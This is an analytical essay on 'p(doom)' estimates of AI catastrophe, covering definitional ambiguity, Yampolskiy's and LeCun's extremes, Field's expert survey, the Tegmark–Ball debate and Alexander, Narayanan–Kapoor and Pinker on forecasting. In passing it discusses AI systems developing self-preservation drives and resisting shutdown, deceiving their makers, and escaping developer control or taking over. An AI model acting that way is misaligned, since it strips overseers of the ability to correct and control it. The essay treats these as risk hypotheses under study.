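A second number often clarifies a p(doom) estimate more than a longer definition does. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, told Shapira that his p(doom) was about 12 percent and his probability of extinction by 2050 at least 9 percent, according to a viewer who compared him with Christiano. Extinction within a few decades therefore accounts for at least three quarters of Buterin's p(doom). On Christiano's list, the deaths of most humans account for 20 of 46 points, or 43 percent, and some of those deaths might come after 2050. Christiano would look almost four times as worried as Buterin if only their p(doom) figures were compared, but the gap between their estimates of early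 mass death is much smaller.

Definitions get lost when other people repeat a number. Christiano had published his definitions before the headlines of 3 May appeared. A September 2026 Axios article noted the different senses of "doom" but still put Elon Musk's p(doom) of around 20 percent next to Dario Amodei's 10 to 25 percent chance of a "catastrophic outcome", without defining either. Asking speakers to be careful can solve only part of the problem if journalists who know about the ambiguity still print the figures together.

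Another reply to the critic was that "I'm worried about AI risk" is at least as vague as a p(doom) of 50 percent, and that listeners at least learn from the percentage that the speaker is alarmed. The critic agreed that vague statements are fine, because nobody has time to spell out everything, but he objected to ambiguity that people don't notice. Someone who hears "40 percent" thinks they have understood it, whereas "I'm worried" is so plainly vague that they may ask what the worry is.

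His answer fits Christiano's case. The reader who misjudged Christiano's position was well informed and had a carefully considered figure of their own, but discovered the mistake only when the longer list appeared. If Christiano had said only that he was "quite worried", the reader could not have made that error, and nobody could have used the phrase to rank him between Musk and Amodei.

The answer is less convincing for conversations, where a listener can ask a follow-up question. *In partial defence of p(doom)* concedes that people mean different things by the term and does not recommend spreading it, but defends the question as a quick way to find a disagreement. The essay gives the example of asking someone who builds AI at a leading company. An answer below 1 percent suggests that the person may not know the arguments, so it would be useful to discuss those. If the answer is 80 percent,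 it would be more useful to discuss what someone in that job ought to do. In either case the next question is "why?", and the reply would soon show whether a person's estimate is low because they expect a few thousand people to survive.

A narrower question would serve the same purpose with less risk of confusion. One commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* considered "What's your P(AI takeover)?" entirely reasonable, and thought it would be crazy to discuss takeover without ever giving a bottom-line estimate. Another said the biggest problem with p(doom) was that it combined takeover, extinction and the loss of all future value, which have quite different probabilities. Both can be right, since Christiano's list gives a separate number for takeover.

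In 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson included the warning in his answer, giving a p(doom) of 5 to 50 percent, "depending on the definition of doom". His range covers the answers to several questions, whereas a range that wide would normally mean the speaker is very unsure about one. Christiano could similarly have said "11 to 46 percent" in 2023. The midpoint of Aaronson's range is 27.5 percent, but nobody could say which definition of doom that figure belonged to.

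Aaronson's range is hard to compare even with his own earlier number. The March 2023 list in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* put him at 2 percent without saying what the figure covered. He may have become much more worried, or he may have been answering a question that his later range doesn't include. The list adds a caution only for Holden Karnofsky, whose 50 percent it describes as the answer to "a somewhat related question", though several other entries needed the same caution.

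By September 2026, when he joined OpenAI's board, Christiano was describing the danger without a number. In a statement quoted by Axios, he wrote that if anyone builds superintelligence before alignment has become more reliable, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it". He added that "most people could die" if that happened. Unlike the 2023 headlines, he stated the condition and separated loss of control from deaths. But his wording left the probabilities vague, since "expect" might mean 60 percent or 95 percent and "could" might mean almost anything above zero.

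## P(doom) as a sign of group membership among doomers, accelerationists and skeptics

In spring 2024, Elon Musk said at the Abundance Summit that AI had a 10 or 20 percent chance of ending humanity, but that the likely good outcome outweighed the bad one. Roman Yampolskiy replied that Musk was "a bit too conservative" and that people should stop developing the technology. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* placed Yampolskiy, at 99.999999 percent, at the most pessimistic end of the scale and Yann LeCun, at less than 0.01 percent, at the most optimistic. Both are computer scientists with access to the same research, so a gap this wide suggests that a p(doom) figure may show which side someone is on as much as what they expect.

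Yampolskiy puts humanity's chance of avoiding doom at one in 100 million. On the podcast *Digital Disruption*, host Geoff Nielson asked him whether 99.99 percent was the right figure for doom or was missing a couple of nines. "Keep adding nines," Yampolskiy said, explaining that he added another each time he met someone who expected doom for reasons independent of his own.

This would work if the reasons were independent. If each of eight separate dangers had a 90 percent chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving all eight would be 0.1^8, or one in 100 million. But many of the dangers people describe depend on the same assumption, that someone will build a superintelligence nobody can control. If that assumption is wrong, none of those dangers would arise.

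Yampolskiy also told Nielson that he could be wrong, since one of his arguments might contain a mistake. If he gave that a 1 percent chance and thought humanity would have even odds of survival in that case, his p(doom) could be no higher than 99.5 percent. To keep it at 99.999999 percent, he would have to put the chance of such a mistake at no more than one in 50 million, which is hard to justify for any argument with several steps.

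LeCun's figure has the same problem in the other direction. A one in a thousand chance that he is badly wrong about AI, combined with a 10 percent chance of extinction in that case, would account for all of his 0.01 percent. His comparison with an asteroid strike doesn't support the figure, because astronomers can count asteroids and date the craters of past impacts, and nobody has a record like that for superintelligence. He sounded just as certain when asked whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, calling the idea "complete B.S.", as TechSpot reported.

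The last six nines make hardly any difference to what a person should do. Anyone who believed in a 99 percent chance of extinction would presumably want to stop AI development just as much as Yampolskiy does. Listeners learn from the extra digits how convinced he is and where he stands relative to everyone else. Nielson introduced him as being "as far as you can get on the AI doomer scale". This doesn't make him insincere, because a person can hold an extreme belief and also choose a number that places them at the far end of a debate.

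### King's shibboleth argument

In a 2024 post, Isaac King called p(doom) a shibboleth, a word that shows which group a speaker belongs to. King thought this mainly helped the other side, because once people who worry about AI share a catchphrase, opponents can treat them as a single group and dismiss them all when one makes a bad argument. For example, someone who notices that no evidence could support Yampolskiy's 99.999999 percent might conclude that every p(doom) is nonsense, including Yoshua Bengio's 20 percent, which came from different reasoning.

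King called the post "complete speculation", informed by a lot of arguing on Twitter. One piece of evidence was a joke, which King half remembered but could not find again, about effective altruists now barring anyone with too low a p(doom) from their "cuddle pile".

A commenter replied that believing AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone was a shibboleth "1000x stronger" than the term "P(doom)" and much easier to ridicule. If so, dropping the term would accomplish little. King disagreed but wasn't sure why, and suggested that people react more to familiar phrases than to ideas. Many people reject the label "effective altruist" but still try to give to effective charities, and King hoped that people who would never call themselves doomers might similarly accept that AI is risky. One participant in the discussion strongly favored a slowdown in AI but had avoided the effective altruist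 label because of its association with atheism.

Attacks on AI safety advocates in September 2026 give some support to both. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) described Twitter accounts that accused people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign for left-wing or globalist causes. Johnston is an advocate for the people under attack and blamed industry insiders for spreading the story. The accusations covered anyone who warned publicly, whether or not they had ever said "p(doom)", as the commenter would have predicted. But an account linked to the Department of War attacked a label. According to Dhruv Mathur (2026), in the student newspaper Felix, it posted a picture of President Trump with a caption that disputed no claim about AI and said the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country".

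### Who counts as a doomer

"Doomer" has no agreed threshold. One poster on a forum for effective altruists thought it meant someone with a p(doom) above about 80 percent, but heard several different definitions after asking a few people at a party. Some people use it for anyone who considers extinction plausible enough to be worth preventing, which would include the heads of several AI companies. Others reserve it for those who consider extinction very likely, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky. Liron Shapira calls himself a doomer at about 50 percent.

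The post argued for dropping the word "doomer". Someone who says "Given the evidence I have, I expect X" can revise that expectation, but "doomer" makes the expectation part of their identity. The author drew on an essay by the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who argued that people can't have a useful argument about anything that has become part of their identity. The label also tends to come from outside the group, and it resembles "boomer", which younger people use to dismiss their elders' opinions. The author preferred "AI pessimist" or a plain description such as "people who assign 80+% to doom".

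A critic of the doomers replied that they should find a better name themselves. When the critic called them "AI safety", people complained that the phrase now belonged to a group with a different political program, and when the critic called them "doomers", people complained that it was rude. The critic chose the rude term over the inaccurate one. The critic has a fair point, because people need a short word for a group they want to discuss. "Doomer" has also become less hostile in some settings. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces interviews with Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and others by describing doomers as a "small but influential community", with no apparent contempt.

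Accelerationists are often less polite. Clarke's *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic* quotes two reactions to a free month-long residency for people who make videos about the dangers of AI. The investor Marc Andreessen called the core of "AI doomerism" a "Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money" and said an outer circle of young people had believed the propaganda and ruined their lives. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as Beff Jezos, called the project evil and said the anxiety it caused would be more dangerous than AI products. Neither comment addressed whether AI might kill people.

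Public lists give Andreessen's p(doom) as 0 percent. The software engineer Grady Booch, who isn't known as an accelerationist, gave roughly zero and compared it to the chance that all the oxygen in his room would move to one corner and suffocate him. An exact zero is an odd estimate because no evidence could raise it, not even an AI system taking over a country. People revise a probability by multiplying its odds by a factor that reflects how well new evidence fits, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. An exact zero makes more sense as a refusal to take the question seriously. King reported that accelerationists on Twitter often refused more directly, by calling the number made up.

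But a very low figure does not show which side a speaker is on. Internet of Bugs, in *AI Doomer Doublethink*, divides the debate into accelerationists, doomers, cheerleaders and skeptics, and places itself in the last group. These skeptics object that AI is already harming people through disinformation, faulty facial recognition and invented court cases. A skeptic could put the chance of extinction near zero and still want strict regulation, while an accelerationist with the same figure wants hardly any.

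Some critics see doomers and accelerationists as branches of one family. The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 for seven overlapping ideologies, among them transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism. A writer in Prospect uses the term to criticize both camps but considers both sincere. To someone who thinks all talk of superintelligence is a fantasy, a person's willingness to answer the p(doom) question at all may be more revealing than whether they say 1 percent or 50.

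### Two clusters among AI experts

Twitter arguments probably exaggerate the camps, because the angriest people post the most. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for these camps in a survey of 111 AI experts. Most of the people invited had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI from 1 to 5 and said when they thought humanity should build AGI.

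The answers formed two clusters. People who expected future AI systems to be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that warnings of catastrophe were overstated and that humans could always turn a misbehaving system off. Field called this the view of AI as a controllable tool. People in the other cluster saw AI as an uncontrollable agent. They expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

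Those who wanted AGI soon agreed more strongly that people can always turn AI off, rating the statement 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted AGI. Whether people will be able to shut an AI down is a technical question, in principle separate from whether someone wants it built. People who are confident that AI can be turned off may see less reason to wait, or people who are eager for AGI may be quicker to believe that it can be turned off.

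Many people don't fit neatly into one cluster. Before doing any reading for the survey, 77 percent of respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks were overstated. These add up to 120 percent, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements, even though the statements belong to opposite clusters. The two views are compatible, since a danger can be both real and exaggerated, but the quarrel between Andreessen and the people he attacks gives little sign that anyone holds both.

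Field also gave each participant one of four short readings. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention extinction. No reading clearly changed people's views, and Field suggested that people may be defensive as well as slow to update. Loyalty to a camp would explain this result, but people who have worked in AI for years also have little reason to change their views after one short excerpt.

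The sample can't support much more than this. Only about one in ten of the 1,090 people Field emailed responded, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. Their average scores are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests there were only seven of them. The nine statements also measure agreement, so we can't use them to tell how a person's percentage relates to their cluster.

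### Tegmark, Ball and which came first

Shapira defended the p(doom) question by saying that the answer carries about one bit of information, but an important one. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a third of his guests, slightly fewer than he estimates, did not give a figure between 10 and 90 percent, learning whether a guest did would provide 0.92 bits, so he is about right.

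Yet Shapira's favorite example, the debate between Max Tegmark and Dean Ball, does not fit his one-bit summary. Tegmark's figure is above 90 percent and Ball's is below 0.1 percent. Both fall outside the range, so one bit would put the two men in the same category, and Shapira needs at least one more to tell them apart.

Max Tegmark and Dean Ball met in November 2025 to debate whether governments should ban superintelligence until the public supports building it and scientists broadly agree that companies can do so safely. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which had published a statement calling for such a ban. Ball had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In the recap in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Shapira said their recommendations were "totally downstream" of their p(doom). He thought they would start to propose very similar policies if their estimates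 met halfway, at 25 or 40 percent.

The figures were less comparable than they sounded. Ball was estimating the chance that AI systems would take control of the world and kill large numbers of people. He said "0.01% or something like that", which Shapira repeated as 0.1. Tegmark was estimating the chance that humanity would lose control if governments imposed nothing like the safety testing they require for medicines. He later said he was quite optimistic, because he expected governments to act. Tegmark had also asked whether a permanent dictatorship like the one in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* would count as doom. Ball left it out of his answer, though he later said it seemed "very likely" to him that AI would lead to a society in which a small, barely legitimate elite rules a large underclass.

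Ball gave several reasons for opposing a ban that have little to do with his 0.01 percent. He thought any legal definition of superintelligence would also prohibit useful systems, and that unions and established industries would use a licensing agency to block products that threatened them. If only an approved group could do the research, it would have a monopoly. Licensing would also make tyranny, his own nightmare, more likely. Shapira's prediction therefore looks doubtful, because Ball at 25 percent would worry much more about losing control of AI but would still have all of these objections. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ball said that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", a principle he could hold at almost any p(doom).

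Some evidence also supports Shapira, since the probability of doom does matter to Ball, along with much else. Ball accepted that lawsuits are a poor remedy for disasters too large for any company to pay for, and that other kinds of policy make sense there. He objected that nobody had shown convincingly how AI would cause extinction. He said the burden of proof for a new regulatory system was high, but he did not rule out that someone could meet it.

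Tegmark's policy proposal may depend even less on his p(doom). He argued that companies should have to demonstrate that a powerful system is safe before they release it, as makers of drugs and aircraft do. He gave the example of nuclear reactors, whose builders must show that they expect less than one meltdown in 10,000 years. Someone with that standard would demand a safety case for superintelligence whether their p(doom) was 1 percent or 90 percent.

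People on either side of the regulation debate may instead fit their number to their side. Someone who runs a campaign against superintelligence, for example, has little reason to look hard for flaws in the arguments that it is dangerous. A third possibility is that neither the number nor the policy position determines the other, because both follow from a belief about how well society can adapt to AI. Ball thinks society adapts to new technologies better than people predict. If he is right, catastrophe is unlikely and there is less need for rules in advance. Tegmark expects machines that improve themselves without humans to move too fast for anyone to adapt, which would make catastrophe more likely and waiting more dangerous.

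The usual examples don't settle whether people's figures follow their side. Steven Bonnell told Shapira at the start of their conversation that he had not read deeply into the arguments and had no strong position, and he ended by raising his figure to 5 percent. He could move easily because he had not taken a side, so his case is a poor guide to people who have. Musk is a better guide because he builds AI and wants to continue. If figures simply followed sides, he would be expected to give a low one, but his 10 to 20 percent isn't low. That range does fit his claim that the good outcome is likelier, and whether people in his position say what they believe is a separate problem.

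A better test would be an experiment in which researchers give people the same evidence about AI, but tell half of them that the remedy is a new government agency and the other half that it is more private investment in security research. The remedy doesn't affect how dangerous AI would be if nobody acted. If people who dislike regulation gave a lower probability of catastrophe if nobody acted when told the remedy was an agency, their side would be affecting their estimate. Researchers could also question the same people every few months to see whether their p(doom) changes before or after their policy views.

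Shapira could test part of his claim by asking each guest what p(doom) would change their mind about policy. If Ball said he would support a ban at 5 percent, that would suggest his policy position depends on his estimate, as Shapira claims. If he said no figure would persuade him, Shapira would need another explanation for Ball's position.

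## Whether an AI extinction probability means anything: Narayanan and Kapoor, Alexander and Pinker

Shapira's question makes sense only if a guest's p(doom) is worth knowing. Two essays from 2024 disagree about how much weight such a number deserves. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2024) argued that people can and should put numbers on events that happen only once (*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*). A few months later, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argued that governments should disregard such numbers when the event is extinction by AI (*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*). Neither essay is a reply to the other. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Alexander's only in their suggestions for further reading, where they write that they "largely agree" with it.

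### Alexander's case for giving a number

Alexander's imagined opponent says a 45 percent chance of people landing on Mars before 2050 must be made up, because nobody can repeat the event and count the results. Alexander answers with a hypothetical team of experts who study the problem and find it much harder than people thought. Nobody would object if their leader called a landing by 2050 "very unlikely". But reaching Pluto by then is also very unlikely, and so is reaching the Andromeda galaxy, which would take new physics. To distinguish these, the leader needs more and more grades of "unlikely", and listeners have to guess what each one means. A space agency might act differently at 5 percent than at 25, so Alexander thinks she should just say 5 percent. If she refuses, she still has an opinion about the odds, and her audience has to ask more questions to learn it.

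He also denies that giving a probability implies any particular amount of knowledge, and imagines three coins. The first is fair. The second is probably biased, but nobody knows to which side. The third may actually be a roulette wheel or an election, with the outcomes sorted into "heads" and "tails" by someone who won't say which is which. The probability of heads is 50 percent in all three cases, although people know a lot about the fair coin and almost nothing about the third. The same is true of answers in words. Alexander would say "no" if asked whether vaccines cause autism, because of dozens of excellent studies, and "no" if asked whether drinking monkey blood does, because nobody has ever suggested it. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports an answer can ask.

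The coins stop being equivalent once someone tosses them. Suppose the biased coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 90 percent of the time or 10 percent of the time. After one head, the probability of another is 82 percent for the biased coin and still 50 percent for the fair one. Similarly, if two people have a p(doom) of 10 percent, one might stay at 10 after a serious AI accident while the other jumps to 40. Alexander is right that a listener could ask about this, but someone reading a public list of estimates can't question the people on it.

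Many people also take a probability to mean more than Alexander thinks it does. Gold (2026) points out in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most non-technical people treat a percentage from a leading AI researcher as an expert estimate.

Some of Alexander's opponents complain that people quote probabilities instead of reasoning, for example by answering a long argument that the risk is low with Yoshua Bengio's estimate of 20 percent. Alexander compares this to telling someone that climatologists believe in global warming, which isn't an argument but is a reason to go and read the arguments of people who know the subject. The comparison supports taking the worry seriously more than it supports accepting the 20 percent figure. Climatologists largely agree and can point to measurements, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, considers the risk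 from AI negligible.

Alexander later used other people's estimates in a way that avoids this problem. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, October 2026) responds to the charge that AI companies talk about extinction to boost their stock. It cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The survey supports Alexander's response as long as the researchers were sincere, even if their estimates are wrong.

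Alexander accepts that probabilities about AI are "more lightly held" than probabilities about Mars, but still thinks a number is the best way to express a lightly held opinion. He writes that someone who knew nothing at all should give a 50 percent chance that AI is capable of destroying the world. In his view, people find this absurd because they do know things, such as that most technologies have not destroyed the world and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts.

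The podcast episode *contra scott alexander on probability* criticizes Alexander's use of 50 percent, which does seem to be a mistake. The unknown coin has a 50 percent chance of heads because the secret labels make heads and tails interchangeable. Nothing makes "AI destroys the world" interchangeable with "AI doesn't". A person who knew nothing could just as well list three outcomes: everyone dies, people survive under AI control, or people survive and stay in charge. Giving each 50 percent would add up to 150 percent. Not much of Alexander's case depends on this, since he doesn't think anyone is that ignorant. But it means people can't get a starting figure from ignorance alone and have to decide what AI resembles.

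### Three ways to justify an estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor think that this decision has no good answer. They are less interested in whether a person may hold a probability than in whether it should persuade anyone else. If they announced an 80 percent chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for evidence. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a reason, unlike someone who gives odds on the Kentucky Derby, which the public is free to ignore. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would hurt the people and companies who benefit from open models. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not cause such harm on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. So they look for a justification that could convince a skeptic, and they know of only three kinds.

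The most common way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, a group that forecasters call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgment, but for car accidents a different choice might change the answer by only about 20 percent. The choice is harder for political events. No country had left the eurozone when people were predicting a Greek exit in 2015, but Philip Tetlock has argued that forecasters could still compare it to failed negotiations, countries withdrawing from international agreements, or forced currency conversions.

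To estimate the risk of AI extinction, people have tried three reference classes: the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know. Alexander starts with a reference class of past technologies, which gives a risk near zero, and then raises his estimate because AI seems more dangerous than a technology like the nutcracker. That adjustment accounts for almost all of his 20 percent, and the reference class gives him no way to determine how large it should be.

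Theory can take the place of past cases if it describes the process well enough. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel inside one of six busts of Napoleon. Scientists can do something similar for asteroids. They infer how often large impacts occur from thousands of observed small ones, and they use data from nuclear tests to help calculate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computation human-level intelligence needs by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption far shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation. The assumption also has no bearing on whether people could control such an AI.

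That leaves personal judgment, and their main evidence about it comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. For months, AI experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records of predicting world events) tried to persuade each other about the risk of extinction by 2100. The median AI expert put extinction from AI at 3 percent, and a quarter said 12 percent or more. The median superforecaster said 0.38 percent, and only a quarter said 1 percent or more. Few people changed their minds, even though the organizers paid them for persuading others.

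Narayanan and Kapoor also found that the participants' reasons were the kind of speculation anyone might offer, such as that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet because computers run faster in the cold. Narayanan and Kapoor would choose the superforecasters if they had to rely on one group, but they think even 0.38 percent might be far too high.

The tournament is better evidence for their view than the lack of a reference class. People often predict unusual events reasonably well without an obvious set of similar past events to count. In the tournament, though, months of argument did not narrow the eightfold gap between the two groups' medians, as they should have if either group had known something that settled the matter.

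### What a good record can show

A listener might still decide whom to believe by looking at who has been right before. Alexander's example is Samotsvety, a team that wins forecasting contests and sells its services to businesses. Suppose it gives a 17 percent chance that a president will be impeached. The team's figures are well calibrated, and other good forecasters would independently reach a similar number. The number goes up when impeachment becomes more likely, and an oil trader who relied on such numbers would, over many questions, do better than one who guessed. Alexander sees no reason not to call this number the probability of impeachment. If someone objects to the word "probability", he is willing to say "shmrobability" instead, and his shmrobability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 is 20 percent.

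That last step is too quick, because the 20 percent has almost none of the properties that made the 17 percent special. Nobody can check whether it is calibrated. Superforecasters' median estimate in the tournament was only about a fiftieth of it. Traders can't use it to make money over many bets, because extinction can happen only once. It can still rise and fall with events, but people who disagree about the level of risk often disagree about which events should raise it.

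Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the same objection with a hypothetical forecaster who has an excellent record on elections and then predicts, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The forecaster's record is no reason to believe this, because predicting elections is too different a skill. They think AI extinction is just as different from anything forecasters have a record of predicting.

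Narayanan and Kapoor also make a statistical argument. Suppose forecaster F always knows and reports the true probability of an event, and forecaster G does the same but never gives a figure below 1 percent. F is better, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95 percent chance of scoring higher under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another. They conclude that a habit of overestimating very small risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

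This is an exaggeration. The numbers are so large because F and G answer different questions and are compared on their total scores, so luck on ordinary questions outweighs the few on which G's habit matters. Someone who looked only at events G put at 1 percent would notice much sooner. The true probabilities of those events average half a percent in this setup, so about 10 out of 2,000 would happen, instead of the 20 that G's figure implies. If G's figure were right, a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. If the true probabilities were one in a million, 500 events would be plenty, because G's figure implies that five would happen and almost certainly none would.

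So it is possible to identify a forecaster who habitually overestimates small risks. But a forecaster's record on other questions, such as unlikely elections, doesn't establish whether they are right about AI, however good or bad that record is. The comparison with aliens is therefore the better of the two arguments, and Alexander seems to accept at least part of it. In November 2026, he reported in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and wrote that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on other kinds.

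Waiting does not help much either. Suppose one person gives extinction a 10 percent chance per decade and another gives it 1 percent. If humanity survives the next ten years, the first had given that result a 90 percent chance and the second 99 percent. The evidence favors the second person by 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to 1. A listener who had thought the two equally likely to be right would then be about 52 percent confident in the second. At that rate, it would take roughly 240 years of survival for the evidence to favor the second person by 10 to 1. Extinction would immediately favor the first person by 10 to 1, but no one would be alive to use that evidence.

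They could learn more from a disagreement about something short of extinction. Suppose the first person also gives a 50 percent chance that an AI system will escape its developer's control within three years, and the second gives 5 percent. Three years without an escape would favor the second by 0.95 to 0.50, or 1.9 to 1, which is about as much evidence as seven decades of survival. This is evidence about extinction only if the first person's fear of extinction depends on such escapes. If it does, an escape would be strong evidence for the first person's view, and both people would probably survive it.

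### What governments should do with the estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published figures are too high, partly because people who become AI researchers tend to believe already that AI can change the world, and because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism. One popular scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0 percent to an event that then happens, so Narayanan and Kapoor think an unsure forecaster is wise to choose a higher number. They leave aside most reasons why forecasts might be too low because, in their view, only people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their estimates.

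Narayanan and Kapoor ask only that forecasters explain their methods, not that they stop publishing. They are more optimistic about forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects than about forecasts of extinction, but those can mislead too. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought that performance on these exams gave governments very little information.

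Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to reject policies that make sense only if the risk is high, especially restrictions on AI development. They favor policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

Shapira answered within about a week in Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), which accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology", the theory behind subjective probability. The charge is mostly wrong, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can give probabilities for unique events. Hickman, who worked on Metaculus, comes closer to the real disagreement in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), which defends such probabilities as useful in general and sometimes useful for policy.

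A reader made a stronger objection in a comment under the essay. The reader agreed that the forecasts were unreliable, but pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that restrictions on AI are "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). That is also a judgment about the probability of extinction, and it has no better reference class than the forecasts they reject. The reader also asked why policies should have to be helpful if the risk is negligible but not have to be helpful if it is high.

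Narayanan and Kapoor can fall back on their principle that a government needs a publicly defensible reason before it restricts anyone. That principle doesn't depend on forecasts, but it doesn't settle who bears the burden of proof. Someone could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about forecasting and still agree with Max Tegmark, who puts that burden on AI companies.

Another commenter raised a problem that would remain even if the forecasts were accurate. If people were certain to deflect any large asteroid, the probability of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but people would still need to prepare. A government should therefore look at the risk if nobody acts. That risk is easy to define for asteroids but not for AI, because companies work on controlling their systems anyway in order to sell a product that does what customers want.

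### What a range such as 10 to 90 percent can mean

Some people give a range instead of a single figure. Public lists put both Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, at 10 to 90 percent. The two may not hold the same view, because people can mean several different things by a range.

In 2022, Karnofsky discussed a scenario in which very powerful AI arrives soon, and wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in that scenario below 10 percent or above 90. He was saying which of other people's estimates he considered overconfident, and his own could have been anywhere in between. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a paper by Friedman and Zeckhauser that treats this kind of range, the spread of reasonable opinion, as one measure of how much confidence an estimate deserves.

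A range can also describe one person's uncertainty about which argument is right. Suppose a woman thinks the risk is 90 percent if AI systems turn out to deceive their makers and 10 percent if they don't. Her overall probability is 50 percent if she considers both equally likely, but 18 percent if she gives deception only one chance in ten. She could say "10 to 90 percent" in either case, so a listener should ask how likely she thinks deception is.

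Someone else might have nothing more precise than the range. On the betting account of probability, they would buy a ticket that pays a dollar for doom only below 10 cents, sell one only above 90 cents, and refuse to trade at any price in between. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability. The position is consistent, and perhaps honest when there is so little evidence, but it can leave a person without guidance. If a safety measure is worth adopting only when the risk is above 30 percent, they can't decide whether to adopt it from a range of 10 to 90 percent.

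When a range covers very different levels of risk, its average can be far from its typical value. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a contest on AI risk, Alex Bates gives a best estimate of about 1.6 percent for catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but puts more weight on the result that the risk is more likely than not below 3 percent. Bates warns that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty is this wide. For example, if nine of ten equally likely situations carry a 1 percent risk and the tenth carries a 60 percent risk, the average risk is 6.9 percent, even though the typical risk is 1 percent.

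Someone who has to act before finding out which situation is real should use the 6.9 percent, because it is the overall chance of catastrophe. Someone who can find out first should give more weight to the spread, since nearly all the danger comes from one situation in ten. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts are inflated, and they note that scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting the average even when their "true belief" might be closer to the median. In this example, a forecaster who exaggerated nothing would still report an average almost seven times the median.

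### Pinker and Alexander, September to November 2026

On 20 September 2026, Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker had called most scenarios of AI doom preposterous. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He thought a debate with an audience vote would reward clever put-downs, and he didn't like the idea of staking money on the vote. He shared Alexander's appreciation of bets but asked, "shouldn't these be over verifiable predictions, not audience persuasion?"

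This is a good rule, but extinction suits it worse than any other subject, as the survival example shows. It does suit many of the beliefs that lead people to a high or low p(doom). One is whether AI systems would keep getting more intelligent, which Alexander (2026) took up first in his reply of 6 October, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He accused Pinker of doubting it in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and of being wrong each time. If Alexander is right about that record, it is a reason to trust Pinker less on how capable AI will become. It is a much weaker reason to accept Alexander's 20 percent, because people who correctly predicted the progress still disagree about whether it will kill anyone.

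On 23 November, Pinker (2026) reported in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander puts the probability of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three, which made it more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. The odds for Rubio came from a prediction market, where people bet money and will find out in 2028 who was right. Nobody could collect on a bet on extinction, so the comparison makes Alexander's figure sound more solid than Pinker thinks it is.

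Pinker's summary also has two mistakes. By writing "between", he presents two separate estimates as a range, though the one-in-three figure comes from a March 2023 essay and the one-in-five figure from a different piece written on another occasion. He added that Alexander "has not given dates", and brought in the year 2027 from *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote. But in his 2024 defense of probabilities, Alexander had given a 20 percent chance of extinction before 2100.

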